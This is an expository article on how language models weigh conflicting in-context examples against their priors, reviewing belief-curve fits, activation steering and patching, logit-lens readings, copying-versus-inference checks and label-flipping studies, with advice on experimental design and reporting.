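If *b* = −4, *γ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.2, then *N*\* = 8^1.25, or about 13.5 examples. With a stronger prior of *b* = −6, *N*\* is 12^1.25, or about 22. The prior's log-odds grew by half in magnitude, but the switch point grew by two thirds because the extra evidence has to come from later examples, which count for less.

| Examples | Log-odds, *b* = −4 | Probability | Log-odds, *b* = −6 | Probability |
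|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 0.02 | −6.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 0.08 | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| 8 | −1.4 | 0.20 | −3.4 | 0.03 |
| 16 | +0.6 | 0.64 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| 32 | +4.0 | 0.98 | +2.0 | 0.88 |

The probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. The log-odds rise steadily, and the change looks abrupt only because converting them to probabilities compresses values near 0 and 1.

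The discount isn't something Bayes' rule supplies. An ideal reasoner with two fixed rules and independent examples would add the same amount each time, as in the first equation. Bigelow and colleagues take the power from reports that the log-probability of a model's predictions follows a power law as the context grows, and they adopt the exact form from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It describes how models behave, and it already concedes that they aren't ideal reasoners. (The March 2026 version of the paper prints one intermediate equation with the opposite sign, which would make examples push the model away from the behaviour they demonstrate. The derivation seems to switch between two definitions of the logistic function. The equations given here follow the consistent ones.)

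Bigelow and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using personality questions that asked whether a statement was something the model would say. Every example in the prompt gave the answer of someone with a particular trait, such as psychopathy, narcissism or a belief that life has no meaning. They used five traits, with 1,000 questions for each. The matching answer was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't match a trait by agreeing with everything. They chose traits to which chat models give a low probability, so the curves start well below zero. They tested 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, drew 100 random sequences of examples for each length, and averaged the probability of the answer that matched the trait.

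They also tested the case closest to those in the earlier sections, a sentiment task on financial news with its three labels rotated so that each took another's meaning. The same equation fit this task (a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and observed probabilities), but the model needed far more examples than it did to take on a personality. They measured the probability of the rotated label against the other two labels combined, not its odds against the ordinary label alone, so an answer that matches neither source also counts as not following the context.

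All the labels in these prompts supported the new behaviour. The assumption that each rule loses probability in proportion to the labels that don't match it also applies to mixed prompts, where the evidence term becomes *γ*·*N*^(1−*α*)·(2*f* − 1). With the values above and *b* = −4, the switch share is 0.75 for 32 examples and 0.58 for 128. The surplus of flipped labels needed for a switch is no longer constant, but rises from 13.5 in the shortest prompt that can produce a switch, to 16 with 32 examples and 21 with 128. Measuring this surplus at different prompt lengths would distinguish the two equations, but Bigelow and colleagues did not run that test.

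### Moving the curve from inside the model

A fitted *b* is only a number that makes the curve pass through the data. To argue that it measures a prior, it helps to change the prior without touching the examples and see whether the curve moves as the equation predicts. Bigelow and colleagues did this with activation steering, which alters the model's internal activations while it runs. They averaged the activations at the last token for trait-matching answers and for the opposite answers, took the difference, and added a multiple *m* of it in a single layer. If steering changes only the prior, it should add a constant to the log-odds:

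log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γ*·*N*^(1−*α*).

In the worked example, a push of −2 lowers *b* from −4 to −6 and moves the switch from 13.5 examples to 22. A push of +1 moves it to about 9. The observed curves shifted in the same directions, left under positive steering and right under negative steering. These shifts support treating the prior and the evidence as separate quantities more strongly than the fit of any single curve would.

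Steering gave orderly results at multiples of up to 3 in either direction for three of the traits and up to 1.5 for the other two. At larger multiples, the probabilities drifted towards 0.5 even in prompts full of examples, as though steering had damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

The fitted equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data, averaged over the five traits. Each fit left out three neighbouring steering strengths, and the equation was then used to predict the results at those strengths. Every fit included all the prompt lengths. The 0.98 therefore supports predictions for untried steering strengths, but it doesn't test whether a curve fitted to prompts with up to 32 examples predicts the result at 128.

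When many readings are near 1, two curves can also correlate very highly despite switching several examples apart, because they still match at both ends. Comparing the predicted switch points with the observed ones is a stricter test. Their correlation was 0.97 for Llama and for Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

### What a good fit leaves undecided

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different law, with separate terms for the prior over tasks, the efficiency of learning and the probability of each example. It was about as accurate as existing laws on GPT-2 models of several sizes. *Belief or Circuitry?* uses the same curve as Bigelow and colleagues to describe how models learn the structure of a graph, with *b* depending on the structure's complexity. If several equations with different terms describe the data about equally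 well, the fit alone can't show which terms correspond to anything in the model.

Even within one equation, different parameter values can produce similar curves. Changing *α* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.5 to *α* = 0 and *γ* = 0.297 makes every example count equally but keeps the switch at 13.5. At 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, the two curves never differ by more than about four percentage points. An experimenter who only counts printed answers on 100 reviews has a standard error of about four points where the probability is 0.2, so the counts could hardly show whether later examples have less effect. This doesn't affect the switch point, which both curves share, but it makes predictions for a different prior or a longer prompt unreliable. The log-odds make the curves much easier to distinguish, because at 64 examples they are +9.9 with *α* = 0.2 and +15.0 with *α* = 0, while the printed answers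 are the same.

A more basic problem is that averaging can hide how individual reviews change. In the worked example, the average probability of 0.20 after eight examples could mean that every review is at 0.20, or that a fifth of them have switched completely and the rest haven't moved. If each review switches abruptly at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread out, the average still follows a smooth S-curve. The curve then shows how the thresholds vary among reviews, even though the probability for each review changes abruptly.

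Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over 100 sequences, each with a random target question, and they note that it fits averages better than raw data. They compare this to crowds of people, whose average judgment can be close to optimal even when the individual judgments aren't. That comparison may be right, but it makes the claim about behavior across many prompts rather than within one. Abrupt changes do occur, as in the near-discontinuous collapse Liu reports when all the labels in a prompt are identical.

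Averaging also distorts the parameters. Suppose half the reviews have *b* = −2 and half have *b* = −6, with the same *γ* and *α* as before. Over 32 examples, the log-odds on every review rise by 8, but the log-odds calculated from the averaged probability rise by only about 5.5, from −2.7 to +2.7. A curve fitted to the average would understate the effect of the examples by nearly a third. A slower rise may therefore reflect more varied priors among the test items rather than a smaller effect from each example.

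### Finding a known rule and learning a new one

So far, the examples have only shifted weight between two rules that were both available from the start. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) argues that this is one of two effects examples can have. In its mathematical model, pretraining supplies several groups of related tasks. Examples can change each group's weight, which the paper calls task retrieval, or pull the groups towards the examples, which it calls task learning. When the groups are tight, retrieval dominates at first and learning takes over as examples accumulate. If the nearest familiar task is the wrong one, the first few examples will make the prior's answer more common.

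GPT-4 did this when its examples showed an altered form of addition. The published error rates show what percentage of answers matched the ordinary sum and what percentage matched the altered one. The last two columns are calculated from these percentages.

| Examples | Ordinary sum | Altered sum | Neither | Log ratio, altered to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 | – |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 | 34.5 | −3.6 |
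| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 | 29.8 | −2.8 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 | 3.7 | +1.3 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 | 1.9 | +1.7 |

The share of answers that followed ordinary addition rose from 25% to 66% before falling, even though every example contradicted it. Without examples, three quarters of the answers matched neither sum, presumably because little in the prompt showed that the task was addition. One or two examples made the task clear and brought out the prior. The log ratio of the two answers rises at every step, so adding examples consistently favored the sum they supported over the ordinary one. An experimenter who tracked only the prior's share would miss this and conclude that weak conflict strengthens the prior. The switch point is a little after four examples.

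The belief curve doesn't fit these numbers well, though. Under *γ*·*N*^(1−*α*), each doubling of the prompt should add more to the log-odds than the one before. Here the doublings add 0.8, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.4. Part of the reason may be that these are shares of printed answers over a mixed set of problems, and averaging flattens the curve. But a model that keeps adding normally on some problems, however long the prompt, would produce the same plateau, and the equation can't represent that because it always approaches certainty.

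The same theory predicts that random labels should help at first, by bringing out the familiar task, and then hurt as more examples are added. Min and colleagues had seen little harm with up to 32 examples. In later tests with more than 32, using models that accept longer prompts, errors did begin to rise.

Controlled training shows more directly how a model can come to depend on rules it already knows. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on mixtures of simple tasks. In one setting, the prompt listed balls drawn from an urn, and the model predicted the next draw. A "memorizing" predictor uses only the urns that appeared in training. A "generalizing" predictor allows for any mix of balls and bases its prediction roughly on the counts in the prompt. With more urns in training, the transformers behaved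 more like the generalizing predictor. With an intermediate number, they resembled it early in training and drifted towards memorizing later. An average of the two predictors, weighted by how well each explains the data and how complex it is, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly with three fitted parameters and no access to the transformers' weights.

Wurgaft and colleagues knew exactly which tasks the training had contained, but nobody has a comparable list for a commercial language model. Their urn task still suggests a third reason for a late switch, besides a strong prior and weak evidence. Given draws from an unfamiliar urn, a pure memorizer settles on the closest urn from its training and stays there, however long the prompt. A language model that could only choose among familiar rules would do the same with a rotation of labels that its training never contained. Its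 log-odds would level off below zero, even as *N* grew.

### A direct test of Bayesian consistency

The fits show that a Bayesian equation describes average behaviour. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) instead tested for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information.

Their example is a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results. A model could predict the next patient's outcome directly, or it could first invent results for some of the other patients without results, add them to the prompt, and then predict. The invented results contain no new information, so the average prediction over many repetitions should match the direct one, which is called the martingale property. If the average drifts, the model's own guesses have changed its predictions.

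Falck and colleagues gave six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, sequences of random zeros and ones, random numbers from a bell curve, and short statements about patients' symptoms and diseases. When the prompt contained 50 zeros and ones and the models generated 25 more, most models stayed within the range that a Bayesian reference model produced. Violations became more frequent when they generated 100 more. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models shown for the patient data, also failed on it. In a separate check, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added data than a Bayesian learner's would.

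Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, which seems right for exact inference. They point out, though, that long sequences are a harsh test. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 22% chance of making at least one in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the sequences short and removed outliers, but they still found failures.

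The log-odds equations have no term for the order of the examples, although order affects the answers. An experimenter can still fit the curve and get a usable *N*\* by averaging over many shuffles of the examples. The resulting *N*\* describes typical prompts of that kind. The fit does not show that the model computes *b* or *γ*.

### Equal answers that respond differently to new evidence

A log-odds of zero also doesn't show how easily the next few examples would change it. For an ideal observer who starts with no view about a coin, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a probability of 0.5 for heads. One more head raises the first to 0.6 but the second only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the belief's content and define the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth.

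They gave language models either a written-out record of 64 tosses or a one-line summary of its counts, which are the same evidence to an ideal observer. They picked cases where the model's estimates from the two were within 0.02 of each other, and added the same sixteen new tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Qwen3-32B responded similarly to both, but not when the question was worded differently.

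In nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new observations when presented as a record, and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models were no closer to 64. Three of the models came close, at 58 to 67 in either form, when they first reasoned in writing, which added the counts to the prompt.

Layout also affected Llama-3.1-8B's predictions. Sixteen new tosses changed the predicted next toss when they were on their own line, but had no measurable effect when added to the end of the existing line of 64. A sweep that puts its extra examples under a new heading may therefore measure the effect of the heading as well as that of the examples.

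Part of this is compatible with the belief curve, which itself predicts that prompts with equal log-odds can respond differently to the same added examples. For example, one prompt might reach zero log-odds through 13.5 contrary examples, and another through a steering push of +4 with no examples. With the constants used above, eight more contrary examples take the first to +1.8 and the second to +2.6, because each additional example adds less and the first prompt already has some.

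Li and colleagues added a steering vector once, at the last few positions of the record, instead of keeping it in place throughout. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, this changed the answer as intended, but after sixteen new tosses at most 24% of the effect remained, compared with more than 40% for a real difference in the record. A neutral passage of the same length left the effect in place, so the new evidence had undone it. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of one-time steering lasted about as well as that of a real difference, or better. Bigelow and colleagues kept their steering in place throughout, which explains why a constant term worked well for them. A constant term may not work when steering is applied only once.

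For a conflict test, the practical solution is to continue after the model has switched, adding correctly labelled examples and recording how many it takes to switch the model back. This number can differ between two models with the same switch point, and the forward sweep doesn't measure it.

### Choosing levels and reporting the result

The first level should contain no contrary examples, because only that level measures *b* directly. After that, prompt lengths that roughly double (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) cover a wide range with few levels, and a second round can add lengths between the two levels where the log-odds change sign. Bigelow and colleagues used every length from 0 to 8 and then widened the steps up to 128.

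The tested levels need different spacing when the variable is the share of flipped labels. In the first worked example, with 32 reviews in the prompt, the probability of the flipped rule is 0.02 with 16 flipped labels, 0.23 with 17 and 0.82 with 18. A sweep in steps of 25% would miss the intermediate values and make the change look abrupt. In long prompts, the useful levels are just above one half.

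Each item should be tested at every level, preferably with several draws of examples, so that it has its own curve and switch point. The median and spread of these switch points are more informative than the switch point of the average curve. Plotting the individual curves also shows whether items change gradually or jump.

An estimate of the switch point should come with an uncertainty interval. The simplest method is to resample the items with replacement about a thousand times, keeping all the levels of an item together, refit the curve each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. If the design used several draws of examples, the resampling should cover those too. The slope at the switch point gives a quick check on the result. With *b* = −4, *γ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.2, the log-odds rise by about 0.24 per example near the switch point, so an error of 0.5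 in the log-odds moves it by about two examples. A flatter curve will have a wider interval from the same data.

An experimenter can test the equation by holding out the longest prompts, fitting it to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the model's results on the held-out prompts. The error is easier to interpret in log-odds or as a number of examples than as a correlation.

Comparisons between models should report the starting log-odds and the later movement separately, because either can delay a switch. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this by subtracting each model's initial forecast, made without evidence, from its later forecasts. After sixteen pieces of evidence, Qwen3 without its thinking mode had moved furthest towards the truth, multiplying the odds by about 2.7, and Claude Opus 5 had moved least, multiplying them by about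 1.4.

Some curves never cross zero, and leaving them out biases the result, as it did with the averages in Naphade's study. Suppose that three of five items switch at 6, 9 and 14 examples, and the other two don't switch within the tested range. The mean of the three that switched is about 9.7. The median of all five is 14, and we can find it without guessing where the other two would have switched.

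| What the curve does | What to report |
|---|---|
| Still rising at the longest prompt, but below zero | "More than 128 examples" (or whatever the limit was), with the last log-odds and the slope there |
| Levels off below zero | The level it reached, and whether the model learned unrelated labels from the same examples |
| Starts above zero | No conflict on this item: leave it out of the switch points and give the number of such items |
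| Crosses zero more than once | Every crossing and the unfitted readings, since the equation allows only one |
| Crosses in some resamples and not in others | The share of resamples with a crossing, and a lower limit in place of a full interval |

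## Checking whether the model weighs evidence or copies labels

A model can produce a curve with a clear switch point without learning any rule. For example, a program could ignore the text of every review and give each label word a probability equal to its share of the labels in the prompt. As an experimenter relabels more of the examples "positive", the program's probability of "positive" rises from 0 to 1, passing 0.5 when half the examples have that label. The experimenter could then fit a curve to these results and report a switch point.

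A model can also copy the labels of similar reviews, in which case it will give flipped answers after flipped examples. The table compares blind copying, which repeats common or recent labels whatever the input; matched copying, which takes the labels of similar inputs; and inference, which works out a rule and applies it.

| Check | Blind copying | Matched copying | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
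| Flip equally many labels in each class | Scores about 50% | Gives flipped answers | Gives flipped answers |
| Replace an example's text with one from the other class, but keep its label | No change | The answer shifts | The answer shifts |
| Use unrelated labels | The same label for every input | The right label for each class | The right label for each class |
| Shuffle the examples | The answer may follow the last label | Depends on how the model searches | No change |
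| Ask for an answer that the prompt never shows | Fails | Fails | Can succeed |

The test inputs should also be new, because a model can copy the label of an identical or nearly identical example.

Replacing an example's text is a simple check because it keeps the order and balance of the labels the same. Gao and Gao tried this on prompts with six examples. Swapping one sentence for a sentence of the other class lowered the log-odds of the original answer by 2.87, which divides the odds by about 18. Swapping it for another sentence of the same class changed the log-odds by only 0.08. Copying labels without using the text can't explain this difference.

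Gao and Gao traced the effect to attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at the label that follows it. About ninety later heads compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. Because this copying amounts to a vote among the examples of the same class, "copying labels" and "weighing evidence" can describe the same calculation.

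The vote isn't ideal. With one example per class, the model predicted the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 60–80% for two per class and 96% for six. Much of the copying starts only when a label has appeared twice, whereas an ideal observer would learn from single examples. One of the copying heads gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. Extra examples therefore shared a nearly fixed amount of attention, which may be one reason later examples count for less. Shuffling the examples also changed the log-odds by more than 1 on half the prompts, though it left the average unchanged.

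Only the last check in the table separates matched copying from inference. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the example of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", which should lead to "Cairo", an answer the prompt doesn't contain. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy on labelling tasks falls sharply when the right label is missing from the examples, but generally not to zero. In both cases, though, the model could get the answer from training. A conflict test needs an answer that the prompt doesn't show and training doesn't favour. The altered addition test on GPT-4 comes close, since after sixteen examples 83% of the model's answers were altered sums, which it had to calculate for new problems.

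### Eight examples that all say "cat"

*In-Context Fixation*, a May 2026 preprint by Liu, shows how hard it can be to interpret a graded series without these checks. It tests six base models (models without instruction tuning) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt has eight short animal descriptions, *k* labeled "cat" and the rest "dog". The score is the share of dog descriptions for which the model gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

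| Model | Balanced labels (%) | All eight "cat" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53 ± 27 | 0 |
| Pythia-1B | 56 ± 35 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51 ± 39 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 ± 25 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70 ± 21 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86 ± 7 | 0 |

Accuracy fell as *k* rose in every model. In Qwen3-8B, it dropped from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. Liu found similar drops for sentiment, temperature and size in the three models tested on all four tasks. Doubling the prompt to sixteen examples didn't help Pythia-1B, which still scored 0% when all the labels agreed.

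The design changes the balance of the labels and their correctness at the same time. Going from four correct labels of each kind to eight "cat" labels makes four labels wrong, but it also removes "dog" from the answers in the prompt. A blind copier would answer "cat", and so would an ideal observer, because the rule "everything is labelled cat" fits all eight examples while the ordinary rule fits only four. If the observer expects a fifth of labels to be wrong, each of the four wrong labels favours the constant rule by a factor of four, which multiplies to a factor of 256. Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a constant answer, so we can't tell from the collapse alone whether a model copied or inferred.

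Scoring only dog descriptions adds to the problem, because a model that always answers "cat" and a model that has learned to swap the two labels both score 0%. Liu left out the cat descriptions because a model that always answers "cat" gets them right automatically, but scoring them separately would distinguish the two models.

The last step of the series, from seven "cat" labels to eight, also differs from the earlier ones because it removes the only remaining "dog". Liu suggests that the sudden drop reflects a threshold at which the model commits to an answer, but the position of the "dog" label could also explain it. In a separate test, one correctly labelled dog just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. If a "dog" label worked only in the last three of the eight positions, random orders would give an average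 of 37.5%, close to the 42% that Qwen3-8B scored. The spreads of 27 to 39 points in the three smallest models also suggest that many of their answers depended on the order of the examples, even when every label was correct.

### Replacing part of the model's calculation

Liu looked for the source of the collapse with activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on two prompts that end in the same question, saves some of the internal activations from one run, and inserts them at the same place in the other. If the answer moves towards that of the first run, the inserted activations carried information that matters to it. The usual score is

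recovery = (*P*(patched) − *P*(conflict)) / (*P*(control) − *P*(conflict)),

where each *P* is the probability of the right answer. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the control result.

In Pythia-1B, the probability of "dog" averaged 0.048 when all the labels were "cat" and 0.443 when the labels were balanced and correct. Liu took the attention outputs at the last token from the balanced run and inserted them into the all-"cat" run at three of the sixteen layers, which raised the probability to 0.431. Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%, with a 95% interval from 84% to 112%.

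The two prompts end in the same token, and the examples can influence the calculation at that token only through attention. Replacing the attention outputs at every layer must therefore reproduce the control answer exactly in any transformer, so Liu's 100% recovery from patching all sixteen layers of Llama-3.2-1B was guaranteed. The informative result is that patching three layers was nearly enough in Pythia, where the average recovery across all 560 possible sets of three was only 18%. In Llama, the best three layers recovered 42% and the best five recovered 89%.

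The patch therefore shows where the examples' influence reaches the answer, but not what kind of influence it is, because a model that had inferred "everything is labelled cat" would also have to carry that conclusion to the last token. The inserted activations come from a prompt with correct labels, so they partly replace the misleading evidence with good evidence. When Liu switched off the individual heads that most promoted "cat", the collapse remained and accuracy with balanced labels fell, so those heads seem to promote labels in general.

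### What an ideal observer would make of nonsense labels

Liu's strongest claim against Bayesian accounts rests on prompts with varied, meaningless labels. Each of the eight descriptions is labeled foo, bar, vex, nit or orb. In four models, these words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would treat such a mixture as uninformative and return to the ordinary answer.

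An observer can use the mixture to judge whether "dog" comes next, though it helps little in predicting which nonsense word does. An observer might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the labels are ordinary animal names, expecting a fifth of them to be wrong and assuming that the wrong ones are random nonsense words. Each nonsense label is then five times as probable under all-nonsense labeling as under ordinary naming. Eight of them shift the odds by a factor of 5⁸, or about 390,000, which lowers the probability of ordinary naming to about 0.26% and that of "dog" to about 0.2%. The figures depend on the starting odds, but a label that never appears in the prompt is a poor guess for an ideal observer too.

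Liu also describes the labels in the prompt as an "exhaustive answer vocabulary", which the results don't quite support, because between a third and more than half of the probability went to words outside the set of five. In another test, with four animals to tell apart, the labels included "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog". The probability of "dog" for a dog description was 0.035 in Pythia-1B, but 0.345 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.409 in Qwen3-8B, which still answered "dog" on nearly half of the items. We would expect this from an observer who infers from the three names that the labels are animal names. The result shows that a model can answer with a label missing from the prompt when the other labels make that answer plausible, but it doesn't establish that these models are Bayesian, because it could also come from copying mixed with a strong prior.

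### Reading answers from the middle layers

The logit lens is a way to read a model's provisional answer before it has finished its calculation. It takes the activations at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final layer's activations into word probabilities. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used it on eleven models and fourteen labelling tasks. The study avoided the main problem with the all-"cat" prompts by drawing the classes with equal probability and swapping the labels by a fixed scheme, so no label dominated and every wrong label fitted a consistent rule.

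As the number of such examples increased, up to forty, the models followed the exchanged labels more often and weren't simply confused. On nine tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J's rate of choosing the exchanged label doubled as examples were added. In the early layers, its accuracy was about the same with correct and exchanged labels. On all but two of the tasks, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, and accuracy with exchanged labels then fell.

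Removing every layer after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy under exchanged labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points when the labels were correct. Removing just the attention heads in those late layers worked almost as well. The gains were much smaller in GPT2-XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points).

Halawi and colleagues then looked for attention heads that attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the new input. They chose the five strongest in GPT-J using only a toy task. Removing these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and exchanged labels by an average of 38.9% over the fourteen real tasks, whereas removing five random heads had little effect. The heads raised the exchanged label's score well above the correct one's. Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads, after the induction heads that continue a repeated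 sequence by copying what followed it earlier. False induction heads select labels by class, so they perform matched copying, which gives the same answers as the exchanged rule on these prompts.

When the unrelated labels "A" and "B" replaced the sentiment words, the lens's predictions from the middle layers were no longer better than guessing. Those layers had apparently held the ordinary answer from training, which has no connection to "A" or "B". In a conflict test, the lens can therefore show the prior before the examples have had their full effect.

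Liu finds a similar sequence in Llama-3.2-1B, where the lens favours "dog" on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would reach the right answer and then discard it. But Bayes' rule adds evidence to a prior, and if the later layers add the evidence, an earlier reading will show mostly the prior, so the order of the steps doesn't count against inference. The scoring also makes the early readings hard to interpret, because a lens that ranked "dog" above "cat" for every animal would score 100% on dog descriptions. Even with correct, balanced labels, accuracy fell to 49% in the upper layers.

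### One wrong example and no prior

In all of these experiments the examples contradict the model's training, so a wrong answer could come from the examples' influence or from a weak prior. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) removes the prior by using tasks that models can't do without examples. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which from lines such as "8 ? 6 = 14". In the other, it has to learn what an invented word means, such as "zandolex" for purple. Without examples, four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families scored 32–42% on the first task and 3–8% on the second. With four correct examples, they scored 82–99%.

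The experimenters then made one example wrong and left the other three to seven correct. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points and by as much as 58, and it still fell when seven examples were correct and one was wrong. An ideal observer who expected a fifth of the examples to be wrong would still give the right operation a probability of about 98% after seeing three correct examples and one wrong one. The size of the drop also depended on the wrong example's position, although all the examples carried equal evidence. The models did this badly even though the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

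When the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed the example's operation 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. An even split between the two wrong operations would give 50%, so these rates are only 31 and 21 points above that baseline. The models had to apply the example's operation to new numbers, which they couldn't do by copying a label. They seem to have inferred a rule and given far too much weight to a single example. A test that only distinguishes copying from inference would miss this possibility.

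Jiao and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, using a modified prompt that asked for the name of the operation. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a given operation appears in the examples. With one wrong example, the probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers. This is unsurprising, since both were in the prompt, and it doesn't show that the model used them. With the logit lens, clear preferences appeared only in late layers. In the final readings from one set of tests, the right operation had a probability of 0.393 and the wrong one 0.221. These odds, about 1.8 to 1, are lower than the three-to-one ratio of right to wrong examples.

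Removing selected heads improved accuracy in the arithmetic task by up to 11% in relative terms, but by no more than about 2% in Qwen3-4B. Jiao and colleagues deliberately didn't use activation patching to find the late heads. If patching replaces the activations of a head that registers the conflict with those from a correct prompt, the later heads have no conflict to resolve, and the patched head appears to have caused a failure that happened elsewhere. The same objection applies to treating Liu's 98.4% as evidence of where an error occurs.

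### Words on a grid and words on a ring

*Belief or Circuitry?*, a May 2026 preprint, tests copying against inference more directly. Its prompts contain no labels. Sixteen unrelated nouns occupy the points of a four-by-four grid or a ring, and the prompt lists the words that a random walk passes through. Llama-3.1-8B has to continue with a neighbour of the last word. It could do this by copying a word that followed the last word earlier, or by inferring the overall layout. To grade the conflict, the experimenters mixed segments from a grid walk and a ring walk in different proportions.

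The model needed a longer prompt to learn the grid as the share of ring segments grew. The preprint takes this as evidence that two beliefs compete, and argues that simple copying can't explain it. But a larger share of ring segments also leaves fewer grid steps in a prompt of the same length, so a model that only remembers transitions would also need a longer prompt. In the fitted S-curves, the grid started lower than the ring, which the preprint attributes to the grid's greater complexity (24 connections versus 16). With only two layouts, any other difference between them could explain this result too.

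When the two walks used the same words in equal proportions, the model's activations for those words showed the grid along some directions and the ring along others. The preprint argues that copying would have blended the two into one pattern. This separation is its best evidence for inference, although this kind of analysis can also separate the sum of two unrelated patterns into different directions.

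The experimenters also patched activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. Recovery was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30, which is close to the end of the model, where the activations already largely determine the next word. The patch also raised the probability of grid neighbours that never appeared next to that word in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt was 1,400 tokens long and probably contained most of those pairs, so the patch may have carried over memorized transitions.

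A steering vector computed as the average difference between grid and ring activations is less likely to contain the answer to any one question. At its strongest setting, it recovered 45% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, compared with 2% or less for a random vector and for one computed from shuffled labels. It had much less effect on individual pairs that the prompt hadn't shown. The preprint's conclusion that the model both remembers local transitions and represents the larger layout fits the results, but it depends heavily on how the unseen pairs are interpreted. A stronger test would leave one connection out of the grid walks and check whether the model predicts it from the arrangement of the other words.

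## Comparing models of different size and training

If one model starts following flipped labels after four examples and another after forty, their size or their training may explain the difference. It is hard to tell which, because models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. Most of the discussion goes back to a 2023 experiment in which large models followed flipped labels and small ones mostly didn't. The models it tested are now several generations old, but researchers still disagree about what the result means.

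### Five model families in 2023

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. The GPT-3 models had roughly 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the PaLM models had 8, 62 or 540 billion. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the team assumed each series ran from small to large. InstructGPT and Flan-PaLM were instruction-tuned.

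Each prompt contained sixteen examples per class, so a two-label task had thirty-two in total. The team flipped the labels on a growing share of these examples, from none to all, and scored the models' answers on 100 test items per dataset against the unflipped labels.

The last InstructGPT model in the series, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. The share of answers it reversed (*w*) was therefore about 0.84, and at least 0.68. The lowest score for a PaLM model was 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and Flan-PaLM never fell clearly below it. In most families, the smaller models' curves stayed fairly flat.

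The GPT-3 results fit poorly with the claim that size is the deciding factor. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, has nearly three times as many parameters as PaLM-62B, but Wei and colleagues counted it as a small model because it behaved like one. If any model that ignores flipped labels counts as small, no result could contradict the claim.

A better explanation is that davinci was weak at the tasks. On QQP and RTE, it did no better than guessing even with correct labels, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80%. These two datasets therefore pulled davinci's average towards 50% however many labels were wrong.

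### Learning labels that have no meaning

As a control, Wei and colleagues replaced the natural labels with "foo" and "bar". Larger models lost less accuracy from the change and gained more from extra examples. On RTE and a hate-speech dataset, the two smaller Codex models scored near chance, while the largest scored above 80%. On film reviews and several other easy tasks, even small models scored above chance.

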